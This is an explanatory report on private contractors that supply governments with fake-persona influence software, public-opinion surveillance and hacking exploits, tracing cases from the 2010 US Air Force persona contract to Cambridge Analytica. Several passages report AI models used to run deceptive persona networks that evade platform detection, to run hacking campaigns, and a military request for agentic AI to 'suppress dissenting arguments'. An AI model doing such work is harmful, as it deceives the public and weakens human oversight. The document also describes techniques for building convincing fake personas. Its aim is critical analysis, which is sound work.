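# Private contractors and the spread of state influence, surveillance and hacking tools

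## Why governments buy these tools from firms, and how the tools spread

Governments have long paid private firms to do parts of their intelligence and propaganda work, and since about 2010 much of that work has moved into software. Some firms write programs that run fake social media accounts. Others build systems that monitor what a population says and does, or code that breaks into phones and computers. Many also supply the people who operate these tools. Here, "contractor" means a private firm that a government body pays to build a tool, run an operation or provide staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, estimates that about 100 countries have access to spyware from such firms, up from an earlier estimate of 80, as SC Media reported in *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments* (2026).

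Tools that governments buy from firms do not always stay with the buyer. Exploits made for Western agencies have reached a Russian broker, and a British firm with military clients later worked in elections.

### Three kinds of tool

An influence operation is an organized effort to shape what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. Many rely on personas, which are fake online identities, each with its own name, history and accounts. One person can run a handful by hand, but persona management software lets a single operator run many while keeping them from being linked to each other or to the operator. An Istanbul company sold one such platform for use in Malaysian politics. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the operators built it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and describes how it worked. The platform handled about a thousand accounts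 on X. It "warmed up" each account so that it looked like a real user's, and it kept renewing the cookies and internet addresses that X could have used to link the accounts. Operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive from a dashboard.

Surveillance systems collect information about what people write, where they go or whom they contact, and sort it for officials. Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus, for example, buy software that monitors public opinion. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains that this software follows social media posts in real time and warns the client when criticism starts to trend. The same vendors often sell ways to respond to it. One Beijing firm's "Army Dog" system gives human commenters tasks and talking points and tracks what they post, so a client can go from monitoring opinion to trying to influence it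 without changing supplier.

Hacking tools start from mistakes in software. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to make a device do something its owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for that flaw. The name means that the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker knows, the flaw becomes an "n-day", which attackers can still use against anyone who has not installed the update. Modern phones have several layers of defense, so attackers usually have to join exploits into a chain. An exploit kit is a package that picks the right exploits for each device it meets. Commercial spyware is software that firms sell to governments for secretly reading a phone or computer, and exploits are used to get it onto the device. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO sells it as a complete service,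 so customers don't need their own exploit writers.

Exploit brokers are firms that buy exploits from the people who find them and sell them on to governments, sometimes through other brokers. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who typically trade a single component, from resellers, who repackage a finished product with training and support for a new market. Because a broker may sell to another broker, an exploit can pass through several firms before it reaches a government.

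### The case for buying

American intelligence officials have explained their use of contractors more fully than most. *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) traces the reliance on contractors to staff cuts after the Cold War and the rush of work after September 11, 2001. The official reasons include temporary surges in work, one-off projects, expertise that government staff lack, and jobs for which an agency has no funded post. "You can expand and contract more readily using contract personnel," the head of human capital for US intelligence said in 2008. Contractors made up 27% of the intelligence workforce in the 2007 fiscal year. Agencies said they used 56% of their core contract staff for unique expertise, only 5% for surges, and about 10% because a contractor cost less than a federal employee.

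Those figures come from what agencies entered on a form. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 287 contract records for *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), 40% held no evidence for the stated reason. FedScoop reported that 81 of the 102 records citing unique expertise lacked evidence that government employees couldn't have done the job. GAO's sample does not support a general estimate, but it gives reason to check claims of scarce skills contract by contract.

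Governments have good reason to buy exploits from firms, because few people can make them and the work is slow. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people from the trade and from government. They estimated that a few thousand people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, and that perhaps a few hundred could learn to do it well. One exploit against a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work, which a government avoids by buying a finished one. Google attributed around half of the zero-days it caught in use in 2023 and 2024 to firms with government customers, which suggests that agencies do buy them. Saving money is a weaker reason to buy. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw a researcher sells for $100,000 might reach the final customer at $750,000 to $1 million. But a state with no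 hackers of its own may have no other way to get an exploit.

Governments also turn to firms because of the scale of the work, particularly in China. According to Ohlberg, Communist Party leaders saw controlling online discussion as too big a task for party and state offices alone. A 2016 directive then required government units at every level to respond quickly to outbreaks of public criticism, and thousands of offices sought software to buy. US officials have recently made similar points about capacity. In its 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promises to "unleash the private sector", a line quoted in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of "an enormous amount of capability on the private sector side" but denied that he wanted companies to run attacks themselves, according to CyberScoop's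 *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense* (2026).

Governments do not list deniability among their official reasons for buying from firms, so one has to infer it from how the deals are arranged. Roberts and colleagues found that intermediaries in third countries often handle sales when the maker does not want to be seen to take part. Mexican resellers of Pegasus wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker. Anthropic came across a network of about 70 fake news sites whose output suggested paying customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It could not establish who the customers were, and it found no evidence that any government directed the work. These findings are consistent with either a well-hidden government contract or an ordinary private job.

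Looser disclosure is easier to document, though much of the secrecy comes from government customers. GAO had to leave the number and cost of intelligence contractors out of its public report because officials deemed them classified. In China, local offices publish their purchases of monitoring software, but military and intelligence units typically do not give details. Suppliers seldom have a reason to disclose what their clients withhold, and many exploit firms do not advertise.

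### The worry

A ministry that builds a tool in-house is the tool's only customer, whereas a firm has or wants others and must pay wages between sales. DeSombre Bernsen calls the exploit business "feast-or-famine" because a company may live on one or two large sales a year, and a single faulty exploit can push a small one toward bankruptcy. Some agencies forbid suppliers to share an exploit with anyone else, but this is hard to enforce. Researchers increasingly find the same flaw independently, so when an exploit turns up in foreign hands, the seller can blame coincidence and the buyer has no good way to check. Smeets points out in *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that even under an exclusive contract, the broker may resell the exploit or the developer may offer it to several brokers. He adds that repeated dealing through trusted channels lowers the risk, and this is probably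 the best protection buyers have.

Staff also leave. According to DeSombre Bernsen, most people who hunt for flaws professionally quit within a decade. Many employees of the large American suppliers came from the military or the intelligence agencies, so knowledge moves in and out of government with them. Outsourcing may also weaken the buyer. The chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee warned that an agency that hands over too much "runs the risk of hollowing itself out". Such an agency may lack the people to notice what its contractor is doing.

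### Six routes of spread

A route of spread is the way a tool reaches someone beyond its first customer. The cases from 2010 to 2026 involve six.

In a breach, an outsider breaks into the firm's network and copies its code, correspondence or both. If the intruder publishes the stolen files, as happened to the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team, everyone gets the tool at once. Since 2022, North Korean hackers have also targeted individual researchers to steal their exploits. Insiders can steal tools without breaking in because they already have access. An executive at Trenchant, which makes exploits for Western governments, sold the firm's work to a Russian broker.

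Tools spread through resale when a firm or its agent sells the same product to another customer, sometimes one that the maker could not openly supply. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance equipment through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from a reseller of the Intellexa spyware group through a broker in the British Virgin Islands. Responsibility becomes less clear along such a chain, and NCSC analysts have written that intent is hard to assess when the developer, seller or investor is a step or more removed from the attack.

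Skills spread through staff who change employers, much as products spread through resale. People who learned a method while working for one government leave and use it for another, as former American intelligence staff did for the United Arab Emirates in Project Raven. This route is hard to police because they may take no files with them, and a state can forbid people to copy code far more easily than it can stop them from remembering a method.

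Hacking tools can be captured and reused because an exploit has to reach a phone to infect it, and a failed attempt can leave traces there. A target who records the attack, or a security team that studies it later, can take the exploit apart and use it against others, and the exploit stays useful against anyone slow to update. Buyers know this, and some insist on lengthy reliability tests before they pay.

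Methods can also spread without any code changing hands, when others see that one works and build their own version. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents to run much of a hacking campaign. By September 2026 it reported the same approach among every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals, and pointed to free software that reproduces most of the scaffolding used to run the agents. Anthropic mainly sees attackers who use its own models, so this finding is weak evidence of how common the method is elsewhere.

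Investigators often cannot tell how a tool reached a group that was not meant to have it. *Over 100 countries now have access to commercial spyware* (The Mainstream, 2026) reported the leak of a hacking toolkit called DarkSword. Anthropic lists an iPhone exploit chain of that name among the malware of a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. The group may have got it from the leak, or may have bought or captured it earlier.

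### Measuring how far an influence operation travels

The success of an influence operation is harder to measure than that of a hacking tool, which either gets into a device or fails. Influence operators want to change minds, but outsiders can mostly see only their posts. The usual measure is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It sorts operations by how far their content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

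| Category | How far the content gets |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
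| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

A post that calls for violence qualifies for Category Six even if few people read it, so Category Six does not always mean wider spread than the categories below it. Applying the lower categories also takes judgment. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category Two because its material was on several platforms but there was no sign that real communities had taken it up. It gave Category Three to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried them. Category Two seems to fit that operation better, since Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires spread to several communities.

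The scale measures an operation's reach, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and some operations do not seek reach. A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, makes this objection using the example of personas that befriend people and settle into a community over time. Such an operation could score only One or Two and still do what its client paid for.

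### Why the record is lopsided

Most of what outsiders know about these firms comes from accidental exposure or from people working against them. Roberts and colleagues found little public information on the middlemen of the hacking trade beyond hacked and leaked documents, investigative reporting and the occasional transparency effort, so they filled the gaps with anonymous interviews. Other evidence comes from cases prosecutors can bring to court and operations that platforms catch. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Contractors that avoid hacks, staff leaks and detection by platforms leave almost nothing to study.

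The record also has a geographic bias. A 2024 Atlantic Council survey named 49 spyware and exploit vendors, heavily concentrated in Italy, Israel and India. DeSombre Bernsen calls them "likely just the tip of the iceberg" and thinks researchers have focused too much on Israeli and European companies and too little on Chinese and American ones. Even GAO auditors with clearance to see official files judged four of the five kinds of data they examined too unreliable for their purposes.

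Because the total number of these tools is unknown, nobody can say what share of them spread beyond their first customer, or whether contractors lose them more often than governments do. The known cases can show only that a route of spread exists and how it worked.

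## Fake online personas for the US military, 2010 to 2025

On June 22, 2010, an Air Force contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida published a notice to find companies that could supply "Persona Management Software". The contractor was to work at MacDill, in Kabul and in Baghdad. MacDill is the headquarters of US Central Command, which was then running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The notice drew little attention until February 2011, when hackers released the emails of a company that had shown interest in the job.

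### Ten personas to an operator

The Air Force wanted 50 user licenses, each allowing one operator to control ten personas from the same workstation. Every persona needed a background, a history and an online presence that fitted its supposed country and culture. The screen would also show live local information, which The Washington Times (2011) explained as the time, weather and news in the place where the persona claimed to be. This would make an operator in Florida less likely to get the local time wrong when posting on a forum in Kabul.

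Most of the notice dealt with concealment. A computer that visits a website reveals its IP address, a number that outsiders can often trace to an organization or a place. For general browsing, the Air Force wanted a private network that gave each user a new, random address every day and mixed the user's traffic with that of many people outside the military. The supplier also had to be able to give each long-lived persona a fixed address, because an account that logs in from a different place every day looks suspicious. It had to rent servers anonymously from commercial hosting companies, one in the United States and eight abroad, from which personas would seem to connect. Each session would run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the system would delete afterwards, along with any virus the operator had picked up.

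The Air Force even asked for deniability as a product feature. The notice promised that mixing traffic "provides excellent cover and powerful deniability".

Fifty operators with ten personas each make 500 fake people, the total that Dark Reading gave. The later Malaysian platform built with Claude ran about twice as many accounts, but 500 is still a lot for 50 people to keep up by hand. An operator who divided an eight-hour shift equally would have 48 minutes a day for each persona, including time to read what others had written. If each persona posted five times a day, the group would produce 2,500 posts a day, enough to take over a small forum but far too few to matter across a whole social network.

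The contract went to Ntrepid, a little-known firm with staff in San Diego and Washington. Commander Bill Speaks, a Central Command spokesman, told Raw Story that it was worth $2,760,000. That comes to $55,200 per operator, or $5,520 per persona, if Ntrepid supplied the quantities in the notice. Raw Story found it odd that Ntrepid was missing from the government website's list of interested vendors, and Speaks replied that bidders did not have to sign up there. The notice suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Ntrepid was an obvious candidate before anyone had bid. For five of the six items, the Air Force named a product from the Anonymizer range "or equal". Ntrepid marketed Anonymizer, and its chief technology officer had founded the company of that name.

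What the firm delivered is unknown. On April 28, 2011, the programmer and activist Swartz asked the Air Force for the winning proposal and any documents on how the military used the tools, in a Freedom of Information Act request titled *Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011). The Air Force wrote back that it had received the request on August 17.

### What Central Command said it would not do

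Speaks described the contract as supporting "classified social media activities outside the U.S." against extremist ideology and enemy propaganda. The Washington Times, citing documents and officials, reported that troops used the personas to enter extremist chat rooms and bulletin boards, and in some cases to spread disinformation among groups such as al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Infiltration depends more on a few convincing identities than on many posts, so the number of personas is a poor guide to what the program could achieve.

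In a written statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, General James Mattis (2011), then head of Central Command, asked for full funding of Operation Earnest Voice, which oversaw all the command's information operations. It aimed to disrupt the recruitment and training of suicide bombers, deny safe havens to adversaries and counter extremist propaganda, partly through "web engagement". Mattis did not mention personas in that passage, but since the operation covered all such work, the Ntrepid software presumably came under it.

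American law and Pentagon policy forbid the military to aim propaganda at Americans. One federal statute bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorizes it. "We do not target U.S. audiences," Speaks told The Washington Times, adding that Central Command did not conduct these activities on sites owned by American companies. Facebook's rules forbid accounts under false names in any case. In a statement to a Washington Post blog, quoted in emptywheel's *Online Personas and Congress*, Speaks said that the work took place on foreign-language websites. He told The Guardian in March 2011 that the languages included Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, and that none of the covert posts would be in English.

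These limits are harder to apply online than to printed leaflets. Isaac Porche, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, observed that the military could drop leaflets on enemy troops without any risk that Americans would pick them up. Arabic speakers in Michigan, however, can read an Arabic forum. The ban applies only to deliberate attempts to influence Americans, so an operation can obey it and still reach them by accident. It also doesn't protect foreign readers. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called this kind of work "legally developmental", meaning that officials were still working out how old rules applied.

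In the same period, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military to replace the term "psychological operations" with "military information support operations", or MISO. He gave the lead to Special Operations Command, also based at MacDill, which later asked companies for AI systems to do the work.

### The HBGary emails

HBGary Federal was one of the vendors listed as interested in the Air Force's request. It sold security services to government and shared some owners with HBGary, a separate company that analyzed malicious software. In early February 2011, HBGary Federal's chief executive, Aaron Barr, told the Financial Times that he had used social networking sites to identify the leaders of Anonymous, a loose group of hackers. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that Anonymous had been attacking businesses that cut off services to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and that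 HBGary Federal was helping the government track the attackers. Anonymous retaliated by breaking into the firm's computers and posting tens of thousands of internal emails.

Greg Hoglund, an owner of HBGary, had been startled to find the Air Force notice on a public website and called it "pretty sensitive" in one of the emails. Barr had worked out how to make a persona look real. Dark Reading quoted his methods at length, although it wrongly blamed the break-in on the website Cryptome. Barr proposed automatically feeding each account material on its supposed interests and reposting it under suitable hashtags. An operator could also cheat the services that let users "check in" at a location, making a persona seem to be at a conference, and then introduce the persona to people there.

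The emails also described a method for getting close to a chosen person. The operator would collect the target's school, graduation year and home town from social media, then open a Classmates.com account as a member of the same class and a Facebook account in the name of a real person who did not have one. The operator would then send friend requests to someone with 300 to 500 friends, because people with that many tend to accept. By the time the persona approached the target, the two would have friends in common. None of this requires special software, so anyone who read the emails could try it.

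Keeping personas apart was the harder technical problem, since one careless login can link two of them. P2P Foundation's *Persona Management* reproduces a passage from the leaked files in which the firm describes a separate virtual machine or thumb drive for each persona. Each would hold only that persona's accounts, so the operator could not post under the wrong name. The passage is in the past tense, as if the firm had already built these tools. Raw Story took the emails as proof that the firm had made software like that sought by the Air Force, while Techdirt's *More HBGary Federal Fallout* (2011) treated the platform as something the firm's staff wanted to build. The second reading is safer. Either way, the military awarded the contract to Ntrepid, so Barr's emails are evidence of how one would-be supplier thought, not of what Central Command's operators did.

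### Team Themis

The emails caused a bigger scandal because of what HBGary Federal had offered to private clients. In the autumn of 2010 it joined Palantir Technologies, a data analysis company, and Berico Technologies, a consultancy staffed largely by former military analysts, under the name Team Themis. Their prospective customer was Hunton & Williams, a law firm that had represented Bank of America and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. All three contractors had substantial federal contracts and centered their pitch on their government experience.

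Palantir, HBGary Federal and Berico wrote the slide presentation *The WikiLeaks Threat* when many people expected WikiLeaks to publish Bank of America's internal emails. It opens like an intelligence briefing, with a profile of the group's founder, a chart of its staff and volunteers, and a list of its servers. It then lists tactics the firms could use. They could submit forged documents to WikiLeaks and expose them as fakes, or attack its servers to identify its sources, which, according to the slides, "would kill the project". They could also pressure supporters such as Glenn Greenwald, a journalist at Salon, on the theory that most professionals would choose their careers over the cause. The final slide recommends hiring a team already employed by "the most sensitive of national security agencies".

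The plans for the Chamber of Commerce targeted its domestic critics, mainly U.S. Chamber Watch, a union-backed group. An early pitch offered a "corporate information reconnaissance" service. emptywheel's *Themis Applies JSOC Techniques to Citizens “Extorting” from Corporate Clients* (2011) argued that the service turned counterterrorism methods on lawful political speech. *Hackers Reveal Offers to Spy on Corporate Rivals* (Lipton and Savage, 2011) reported a stated goal to "discredit, confuse, shame, combat, infiltrate, fracture" the Chamber's opponents. The price was $200,000 at first and $2 million later. *Hacked e-mails reveal plans for dirty-tricks campaign against U.S. Chamber foes* (Eggen, 2011) described other documents that suggested planting false papers and creating "fake insider personas" on social media.

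The firms did much less than this. They compiled short dossiers on a few activists, with photographs, references to their families and charts of their connections. The Los Angeles Times, in *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce's critics* (2011), judged from the emails that the intelligence gathering had begun "only on a superficial basis". *Democrats call for an investigation of law firm, 3 tech companies*, a news report circulated by Infowarrior, described test runs that collected family and religious details. Barr told a partner at the law firm, for instance, what kind of congregation one critic's family attended and how many children they had. This was already an intrusion on real people, but none of this reporting showed that the firms forged a document, attacked a server or used a fake persona for either client. The bank and the Chamber both said that nobody had hired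 HBGary Federal on their behalf.

It is less clear who knew about the plans. The Chamber said it had never seen or discussed the proposal, but Barr wrote in the emails that his company had spoken "directly" to the Chamber, and another message mentioned a demonstration that had "sold the Chamber in the first place". This evidence is only suggestive, because contractors chasing a sale may exaggerate a client's interest. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company had never condoned such activities and had put an engineer on leave. Salon (2011), which had an interest in the matter because of Greenwald, pointed out that a second Palantir employee had received Barr's original email. Berico said its role was limited to analyzing public information. Palantir and Berico cut ties with HBGary Federal, and Barr resigned on February 28. HBGary suggested that some of the published documents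 might be fake, but Palantir and Berico did not claim that the proposals were fake.

On March 16 a House subcommittee asked the Pentagon for all the contracts that it and the National Security Agency had signed with the three firms. According to eWeek's *Congress Probes DoD and NSA Over HBGary Federal Contracts*, a senior Pentagon official answered that he would have to ask the department's lawyers whether the contracts allowed him to hand them over.

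This case involves two of the six routes of spread. The hackers' breach exposed correspondence and know-how, but not a working product. Team Themis was closer to resale, since firms with government customers offered to use the same kind of skills against Americans for a private client. The ban on domestic propaganda gave the Chamber's critics little protection, because it applies to the Defense Department and its money, not to a contractor working for a law firm.

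A year later, two USA Today reporters investigating a Pentagon information operations contractor became the targets of an online campaign to damage their reputations. In *Rep. Johnson demands investigation into evidence journalists were targeted* (2012), Rep. Hank Johnson's office called on the Pentagon to find out who was responsible. USA Today reported that a part-owner of the contractor later took responsibility and said he had not used government money.

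### The accounts that Twitter and Meta removed

The public then had little evidence of how the military used personas in practice until 2022. In July and August of that year, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for deceptive behavior. The companies shared the data with Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. *Unheard Voice* (2022), a joint report by the two research groups, covers 146 Twitter accounts that posted 299,566 tweets between March 2012 and February 2022. Meta's set had 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts.

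The researchers read the posts, compared the accounts' names, pictures and timing, and traced links to other platforms. They found personas with computer-generated faces, news outlets that posed as independent, short videos, hashtag campaigns and petitions. The accounts addressed people in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world, mostly in their own languages. They promoted the United States and its allies and criticized Russia, China and Iran. Some posts linked to news sites that the US military openly sponsored.

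The tweets drew little response. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data had openly declared their connection to the US military, so disguise brought no visible advantage in this case. The operation seems to belong in Category Two of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, because it appeared on several platforms but real communities did not take it up. These figures don't measure whether a few personas won the trust of particular people, which was one purpose of the 2010 software, but they are strong evidence against the idea that the accounts shifted opinion on a large scale.

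Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the accounts' presumptive countries of origin, and Meta later reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". The researchers did not name a contractor, and nothing public connects the accounts to Ntrepid. But the accounts ran on American-owned platforms, where Central Command had said in 2011 that it did not operate. That promise was a policy, not a law, and Congress had since given the military more latitude by affirming, in the defense act passed in December 2019, that it may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment". In September 2022 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's policy chief, Colin Kahl, had ordered a review of such operations across the military.

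### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Reuters revealed the most harmful known use of these methods in June 2024, in an investigation by Chris Bing and Joel Schectman. In the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military began a covert campaign in the Philippines to discredit aid from China. It used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack the quality of Chinese masks and test kits, and later the Sinovac vaccine, the first vaccine widely available there. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched descriptions given by former military officials. Nearly all were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus".

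The campaign then moved to Central Asia and the Middle East, where accounts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so break religious law. Officials told Reuters that the aim was to counter China's growing influence, after Beijing had spread its own false story that Americans had brought the virus to Wuhan. American diplomats in the region objected, but the military went ahead. Facebook staff spotted the fake accounts and complained to the Pentagon in 2020. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, and the program closed by the middle of that year.

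The main contractor was General Dynamics IT, part of one of the largest American arms manufacturers. Reuters reported that a Pentagon audit had blamed the firm for sloppy work in hiding where the accounts came from. Better concealment would have made the vaccine campaign harder to detect but no safer for Filipinos. Despite the audit, the company won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing covert influence services to the military.

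A senior defense official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged the Chinese vaccine in developing countries, but declined to give details. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the military uses social media and other platforms to counter "malign influence attacks" on the United States and its allies, and pointed to China's disinformation about the origin of the virus. In a document Reuters reported on in July 2024, the Pentagon admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government and said it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness.

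Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. The Philippines had low vaccination rates in 2021, but supplies were short and Filipinos were already wary of vaccines after a scandal over a dengue vaccine several years earlier. The tiny audiences reported in *Unheard Voice* are also a reason to doubt a large effect. Even so, the military risked harming public health in other countries, and the rule against targeting Americans did not prohibit this.

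### Asking for AI agents

Special Operations Command, which Gates had put in charge of MISO, began looking for ways to do this work with far fewer people. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025), an article on the news site The Intercept, described a list of technologies that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. Along with cameras, sensors and directed energy weapons, the list included "agentic AI" to increase the scale of influence operations. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. The command's alternative was a group of language models, the kind of AI that writes text, each with a specialized role. One might watch a conversation while another drafted replies.

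The command's staff wrote that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to engage an audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program could help "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". They also wanted to suppress dissenting arguments. In 2010 the military planned to buy tools that let one person run ten personas, but each persona would still have had less than an hour of human attention a day. AI agents could remove that limit, since a model can write for hundreds of personas at once.

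Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told Biddle that all its AI tools come under the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework, which requires "human oversight and decision-making". He added that the command's internet operations comply with American law and do not target the American public. The assurance on oversight is hard to reconcile with the request, because if people are too slow to take part in the conversation, they are also too slow to approve every reply. Lessard did not explain what the command means by oversight. It may mean only that people choose the audience and themes, set limits and read a sample of the output.

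More posts probably would not have helped the earlier campaigns. The accounts in the 2022 data had published almost 300,000 tweets but attracted little attention. Similarly, OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian operators had used its tools for covert campaigns without much success. However, a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* found that text written by language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda. Biddle also cites Jessica Brandt of the Brookings Institution, who warned that language models could make messages more personal and so more persuasive. If AI does change the results, it will probably do so through long, individual conversations, which the 2010 system could support only in small numbers.

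The request was an invitation to industry and did not commit the command to buy anything. It was separate from the contracts that AI developers hold with the Pentagon. It is unclear from the public record whether the command has since hired a firm to build such a system. If it has, the contract may be no easier to examine than Ntrepid's.

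## SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica: from military contracts to elections

Team Themis offered a private client the skills its members used for government, but got little further than the offer. SCL Group, a British company, made a business of such work, selling research, training and persuasion to ministries for at least ten years while also working for politicians seeking election. Its American election brand, Cambridge Analytica, became notorious in March 2018, when The Observer published the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. He said the firm had built its voter profiles on Facebook data from millions of people who had never agreed to it.

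Nigel Oakes founded the Behavioural Dynamics Institute, a research body, in 1990 and SCL in 1993, according to *Cambridge Analytica linked company taught at NATO STRATCOMCOE*, a report by Latvia's public broadcaster, LSM. Alexander Nix, who ran the group's election work, told British MPs that it had run election campaigns since 1994 and that politics made up 20% or 25% of its business, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018). The committee wrote that SCL had campaigned around the world using techniques the military had developed against terrorist groups. But SCL's earliest documented government contracts date from 2008, so some of its techniques may have passed from elections to the military instead.

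### The government customers

Official statements and procurement records identify this work for governments:

| Customer | When | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foreign Office | 2008 | Not given | Not given |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2009–10 | Two contracts | £125,000 and £30,000 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2014 | Project Duco, a test of target audience analysis | £150,000 |
| NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Riga | Spring 2015 | Two-month training course, funded by Canada | Not given |
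| US State Department | Probably 2017 | Research on potential recruits to Islamic State | $496,232 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2017 | Social media campaign against Qatar | $166,500 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | December 2017 to February 2018 | Not given | Not given |

Bates reported the Foreign Office contracts in *Government forced to defend links with scandal-hit political data firm*. A Ministry of Defence spokesperson gave Middle East Eye a list of that ministry's contracts. LittleSis' *Contractee of Defence Science and Technology Laboratory UK (DSTL)*, a database entry based on reporting by The Guardian, describes Project Duco. The State Department date is inferred from McGrath's *SCL Group Contracts* (2018), a records request that cites two contracts signed in February and March 2017.

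British official accounts of SCL's work appear inconsistent. In the Ministry of Defence's *Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group* (2018), a minister told Parliament on March 28, 2018 that SCL had held two contracts since 2010, the later of which ended in July 2014. This omits a contract that the ministry's own spokesperson said had finished only a month before the minister's statement. The minister added in April that SCL's British site had clearance to hold confidential information from 2008 to 2013. The ministry said another government had needed the clearance for work that did not involve Britain. Yet MPs published a ministry document praising SCL for training ministry staff in psychological operations. They learned from it that SCL had received classified information about operations in Helmand, Afghanistan. Both accounts may be true if the ministry was referring only to the site's clearance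 and the document to information given to SCL's staff.

Some of the work remains secret. In 2019 the academic Emma Briant asked the ministry for SCL's report on a campaign to win back Donetsk, a Ukrainian city held by Russian-backed separatists. A British tribunal dismissed her appeal in 2024, in a judgment published by the National Archives.

Government work also helped SCL find other customers. According to Bates, SCL told potential clients in one brochure that they could reach the company through "any British High Commission or Embassy". In a question to the Ministry of Defence in April 2018, an MP referred to a statement on Cambridge Analytica's website that the ministry had approved the company's methodology.

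### Target audience analysis

SCL sold most of these customers target audience analysis, a way of finding out what would make a particular group behave differently. The State Department's order gives a good idea of the steps. *Cambridge Analytica parent hired by State Department to target terrorist propaganda* describes the contract papers, which the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained through a records request.

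The department's Global Engagement Center, which countered extremist messaging, chose to focus on people in Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Middle East who might join Islamic State. SCL was to study them through at least 50 interviews, preferably 75, and identify the factors that could change the behavior of recruits and recruiters. It would then determine which groups, messages and messengers could influence a decision to join, and plan how to mobilize those messengers. Finally, SCL had to design a way to judge whether its campaign had worked.

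SCL used similar methods in elections. In a promotional case study on Nigeria, which Wylie gave to the MPs, SCL said it had advised a client to persuade the opposition's supporters to stay at home rather than try to win over swing voters, which it thought would be more effective and easier to monitor. Local religious figures then held anti-election rallies in opposition strongholds on polling day. In Trinidad and Tobago in 2009, SCL found that party leaders from one ethnic group struggled to reach voters from another. It therefore arranged political graffiti that seemed to come from young people of all backgrounds. The client party could then adopt their supposed demands and take credit for listening.

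The research the State Department bought was thin. Even 75 interviews across three regions come to 25 in each, too few to represent potential recruits in a single large country. The department nevertheless skipped competitive bidding, saying no other company could do the work, and dismissed rival approaches as "largely based on intuitive hunches or superficial research". GAO found that agencies often had no evidence for such claims of unique expertise in intelligence contracts, which is a reason to treat the department's claim with caution also.

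One customer publicly criticized SCL's training. The Riga center, NATO StratCom COE, had announced that SCL and another London firm would train its staff to teach the method, which the center would later use to build up skills in Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. In March 2018 its director, Jānis Sarts, told Latvian television that the course contained nothing "mega-new", had been poor value and dealt with social interaction, not digital manipulation. The center did not use SCL again. Sarts spoke days after the scandal broke and had good reason to play down the connection, but his own staff had taken the course.

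### From a paid survey to voter scores

In 2014 SCL set out to score tens of millions of American voters without interviewing them. Facebook had allowed apps to read information about the friends of anyone who installed them. It restricted this access in April 2014, but existing apps kept it for about another year. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had such an app. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and signed a contract with SCL's election business on June 4.

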